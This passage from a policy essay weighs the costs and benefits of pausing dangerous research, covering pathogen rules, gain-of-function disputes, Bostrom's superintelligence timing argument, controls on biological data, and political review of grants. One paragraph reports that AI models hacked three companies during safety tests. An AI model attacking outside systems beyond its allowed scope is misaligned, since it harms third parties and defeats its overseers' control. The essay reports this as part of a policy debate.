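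Researchers' accounts are similarly mixed. In a 2004–2005 survey, about 40 percent of those working with regulated pathogens said they had spent research money on security, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up such work. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who faced prison for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Yet in a later survey, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens. They objected far more to paperwork, delays and the fear of being punished for a mistake than to regulation itself.

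### Discoveries never made and accidents avoided

Neither study could count discoveries that nobody made. Counting papers also gives each one the same weight, although a few matter enormously and most matter little. Suppose one project in a thousand leads to a major drug, and a pause cancels 40 projects. The chance that it cancels at least one project that would have led to a major drug is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 percent. About one such pause in 25 would therefore prevent a major drug without anyone knowing, while the rest would seem to do almost no harm.

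Avoided accidents are just as hard to see. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 727 reports of possible losses or releases of regulated pathogens, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. The record is reassuring, but without comparable figures from before the rules, nobody can tell how much the rules contributed to it.

Critics of a pause can imagine any number of lost cures, and supporters can imagine any number of prevented outbreaks. Both should have to name the cure or outbreak and explain how the research would have led to it.

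### Delayed defences, lost researchers and displaced work

Research on a dangerous pathogen often produces the defences against it. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the security laws could hold back work on vaccines and treatments and leave society more exposed to attacks and natural epidemics. Relman later helped raise the alarm over mirror life, so he does not oppose restrictions in general.

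Even a small delay in research can matter when a disease is common. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If the tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended in 2025 would eventually have cut deaths by 1 percent, delaying that benefit by 16 months would result in about 13,000 more deaths. The 1 percent is an invented figure, and most studies don't reduce deaths that much, but a pause that mistakenly includes such work can do serious harm without preventing any.

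AI companies make a similar argument about their own products. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that advanced AI can help experts spot threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster. OpenAI sells these systems, so its forecast needs independent evidence. The argument also applies mainly to models that scientists can already use, and they could keep using them during a pause on training stronger ones.

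A pause can also change who works in a field. During the stem-cell restrictions, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said in The Scientist's article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field". Researchers who wanted to use private money had to raise it and then set up a separate laboratory with new staff and equipment. Gage could turn to other projects, but a doctoral student has only a few years and may have to abandon a thesis. If the most cautious people leave first, the field may be less careful when work resumes than it was before the pause.

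Finally, work can move to places with weaker oversight. Some stem-cell research that lost federal funding continued with private money, without the federal conditions. Virus research that switched to private money would not be subject to many American safety reviews.

### Lives that faster medicine might save

Delaying AI research could do far more harm than delaying research in any single branch of medicine. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, as writing that it could "cure most major diseases". If so, every month of delay harms people who could have been cured sooner.

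Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds an argument on this. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

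(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, whereas a pause means launching later, perhaps at lower risk. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would mean 62 million more deaths. The pause would still save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

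So even this argument can support a pause, provided safety researchers make progress during it. In Bostrom's own model, the best choice is usually to launch at once when the initial risk is low, and typically to wait a few years at most when the risk is higher. Launching early is also better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting then achieves little. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

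Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today. Counting future generations changes the answer, because a delay gives up only a little of the future's value, while extinction gives up all of it. If humanity could last another ten million years, a one-year delay gives up a ten-millionth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that counts only people alive today, but thought it could be one part of a sounder one.

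The reply about future generations depends on the delay being temporary. A pause that became a permanent ban could lose the benefits altogether, and a world without advanced AI would still face nuclear war and pandemics. Some philosophers also deny that never being born wrongs anyone.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's argument even if only the interests of people now alive count. He argues that most people care about what happens after their deaths, and that few would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but a plausible one, and a calculation of life expectancy leaves such preferences out. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. An AI company would be choosing for everybody, unlike a patient who chooses a risky operation for himself.

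### The argument for open inquiry

So far, research has counted only for what it produces. Defenders of open inquiry think that stopping it is objectionable in principle, and they rely on four premises:

- knowledge is valuable in itself;
- nobody can foresee which work will matter;
- scientists have a right to inquire;
- people with the power to stop research will abuse it.

The usual answer to the case for open inquiry is that freedom to inquire does not include freedom to expose other people to grave risk without their consent. Doctors have long accepted this limit. They may not infect people without consent, however interesting the result would be, and few scientists regard that rule as censorship.

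Knowing how a virus adapts to a new host is valuable even if it never leads to a vaccine, so going without that knowledge should count as a loss when weighing a pause. But a pause usually delays knowledge rather than destroying it, and people already accept limits on medical experiments to protect patients, even when those limits mean learning less.

Unforeseeable benefits are a better reason to hesitate before slowing research. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* gives the example of ammonia. When Claude Louis Berthollet worked out its composition in 1785, nobody could have known that Fritz Haber would synthesise it in 1909. Haber's process helped Germany make munitions despite a blockade in the First World War, and decades later transformed farming worldwide.

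Ammonia shows that harms can be as hard to foresee as benefits, so unpredictability alone does not favour either side. The better argument for open inquiry is that science as a whole has done far more good than harm. This is a strong objection to pausing a whole field, but a weak one to pausing a few experiments for which someone has described a specific danger, since researchers can still make unexpected discoveries in everything else they study.

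The right to inquire has some basis in law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The same article gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so patients waiting for a treatment have a claim too. The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

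Article 4 of the covenant permits limits on this freedom if they are set by law, compatible with the nature of the right, and imposed "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant accepted that precaution can justify limits on research with uncertain risks, but warned against letting it block scientific progress. A pause on a few dangerous experiments, with published reasons, could meet these conditions. A vague suspension that also catches harmless work would be less likely to meet them, because stopping harmless work does nothing for the general welfare.

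The argument about consent also has limits. Every driver exposes strangers to risk without asking them. Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. Tuberculosis patients haven't consented to a pause that delays their treatment, either. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which would make the laboratory's risk harder to justify than the delay. But anyone who cares only about the number of deaths will count deaths from either equally. Lack of consent is the strongest objection when the danger is grave, the people exposed gain little from the work, and researchers could learn something similar more safely.

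### Stopping the experiment or withholding the results

Stopping an experiment and keeping its dangerous details private guard against different things, though it may seem better to let scientists do the experiment and withhold the details if thinking and publishing are freer than acting.

| | Pausing the experiment | Withholding the results |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in the laboratory | Prevents it | Does nothing about it |
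| Misuse by someone else | Leaves nothing to copy, unless another laboratory does the work | Works until somebody leaks or rediscovers the details |
| Cost to science | Nobody learns the result | A few people learn it, and others cannot check it |
| Correcting a mistake | Researchers can do the experiment later | They can publish later, but can never take a publication back |

In the 2012 bird flu dispute, the altered viruses already existed when the US biosecurity board considered the two papers, so editing the text could not prevent an accident. According to The New Atlantis, Relman, a board member, dissented when the board dropped its advice to leave out the methods. Supporters of full publication could appeal to the tradition of openness, while the dissenters thought public safety should come first.

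Physicists' attempt to keep nuclear fission secret before the Second World War had some effect, though The New Atlantis calls it futile. In 1940 Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor, which slowed the Germans. Their physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

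AI has revived interest in a compromise that would control the riskiest data and leave the research alone. Some scientists favor this because biology models learn from large collections of data about genes and proteins. Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers endorsed such controls around the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), adding that nobody should post the data anonymously where no one can track who downloads it.

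Controlling access to dangerous data would hinder science much less than banning experiments or papers, because a virologist could still get the data by proving her identity. It would do little about data already online, which anyone can use to train a model further. Axios reports that developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so some are guessing and voluntarily leaving out viral data. Data controls suit dangers that come from information, but they would not make a bird flu experiment less likely to infect the person doing it.

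### Political misuse

The last premise of the case for open inquiry, that powers to stop research get abused, became more persuasive in 2026. In May the White House budget office proposed that senior appointees review research grants and that awards "advance the President's policy priorities". The proposed rule would also bar funding for research that promotes the idea that sex is chosen or changeable, a restriction unrelated to laboratory safety.

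According to CIDRAP's *Trump pushes for more control over NIH research dollars*, several newspapers reported in September that an executive order from President Trump would require a board of political appointees to review applications to NIH. The apparent aim is to use $48 billion in research money to further the president's agenda. Currently, outside scientists and an advisory council review applications, and the director of an NIH institute makes the final decision. The campaign group Stand Up for Science accused the administration of trying "to take control of our science".

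The administration has a case, since the money is public, voters can remove a president but not a panel of scientists, and the proposed rule was also meant to spread grants among more recipients. But grants can be spread more widely without a political test for each study. Under such a test, an appointee who dislikes a university could reject its work without giving a scientific reason, leaving the applicant with no evidence to support an objection.

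A broad safety rule could be misused in the same way. If officials can stop any experiment that "could" have serious consequences, they can stop an unwelcome one and call it precaution. Devaraj and colleagues, who support the ban on mirror bacteria, acknowledge that people can easily use precaution to stop science. A narrow rule is harder to abuse, particularly if officials must publish the danger they foresee and researchers can appeal to someone outside the government. A government that can refuse any grant for political reasons hardly needs a safety rule to block research, so leaving out the rule would not protect science from that government.

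Politics can also spare research that deserves more scrutiny, and many virologists think it has spared AI. The satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, October 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as if they had happened in virology. Competing laboratories leak new viruses into one another and around the world, boast about how dangerous their creations are, and go on regulating themselves. Rasmussen, a virologist, contrasts this with real virology, which universities and governments regulate at several levels.

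*Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that in a single week that summer, the US government banned funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, while Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during safety tests. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* explains that scientists need a certified facility, security clearance, special training and continuing medical checks to work with SARS, anthrax or bird flu. Members of the public can ask an AI model about virology without any of these.

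The virologists are right about the imbalance, though Rasmussen overstates how tightly the law controls virology. Privately funded laboratories in the United States escape many of the rules, and AI companies now face some binding ones in California and the European Union. Handling a virus is also more immediately dangerous than reading about it. Still, an AI system that attacks other companies' computers has caused harm outside the laboratory, and it is hard to see why it should face less outside control than a study of drug resistance. The difference is probably due partly to influence, since tuberculosis researchers depend on federal grants, while AI companies have investors and political allies.

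This is a good argument for stricter oversight of AI, but it does little to justify looser oversight of viruses, because a dangerous experiment is no safer when another field is less regulated.

### Who should decide

Scientists in the field understand the experiments best and can act within days, but they also have the most to lose from a pause. After the First World War, American chemists defended poison gas as the "most humane" of weapons. Their knowledge of how gas worked did not qualify them to say whether armies should use it, but according to The New Atlantis, the American Chemical Society lobbied successfully against the treaty banning chemical weapons.

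Some critics want scientists to take more responsibility for the effects of their work, while others fear that this would only give them more power. In the 1970s, the writer Irving Kristol suspected that scientists who spoke of social responsibility mostly wanted "to run things". The sociologist Edward Shils thought such decisions lay beyond both scientists' training and their legitimate role. Both objections apply as much to scientists who want to stop research as to those who want to continue it, because biologists who call for a pause are also making a choice about risk on behalf of everyone else.

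John Steinbruner, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, proposed a wider panel, an international body of scientists and public representatives that would authorise the most dangerous biomedical research in advance. Brickley reports in *Science police needed?* that scientists usually reacted badly, in a profession where even voluntary limits drew criticism. They had some reason to, because such a body could delay work in every country at once, and its members would have little incentive to approve research if they answered to nobody. But it would also deal with laboratories that move dangerous work abroad, which no national panel can do.

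Devaraj and colleagues suggest that the public's values should guide science policy in general terms, and that experts should apply them to particular experiments. This division of labour is sensible because citizens can say how much risk of an epidemic they would accept for a better vaccine, but can't be expected to know whether a given mutation helps a virus to spread. But experts' answers often contain hidden value judgements, as when a panel dismisses a 1 percent chance as "unlikely".

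Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much risk a country should take, and only they can bind private laboratories. But their rules on stem cell research have been inconsistent. Louisiana banned research that used or destroyed embryos while California voted to fund it, and President Obama reversed Bush's policy in March 2009. Perhaps a democracy should handle moral disagreements this way, but it is a worse way to handle a physical danger, because an election doesn't change the danger.

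Legislatures are also slow. One expert told Scientific American that US lawmakers seemed to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what AI could do in biology before they acted, while policymakers worried that too much regulation would hold up useful research. Someone therefore needs the power to stop work for a few weeks before a legislature can meet. A panel that includes people from outside the field could do that. Its decision would lapse unless elected officials renewed it, so experts could not keep a field closed on their own authority.
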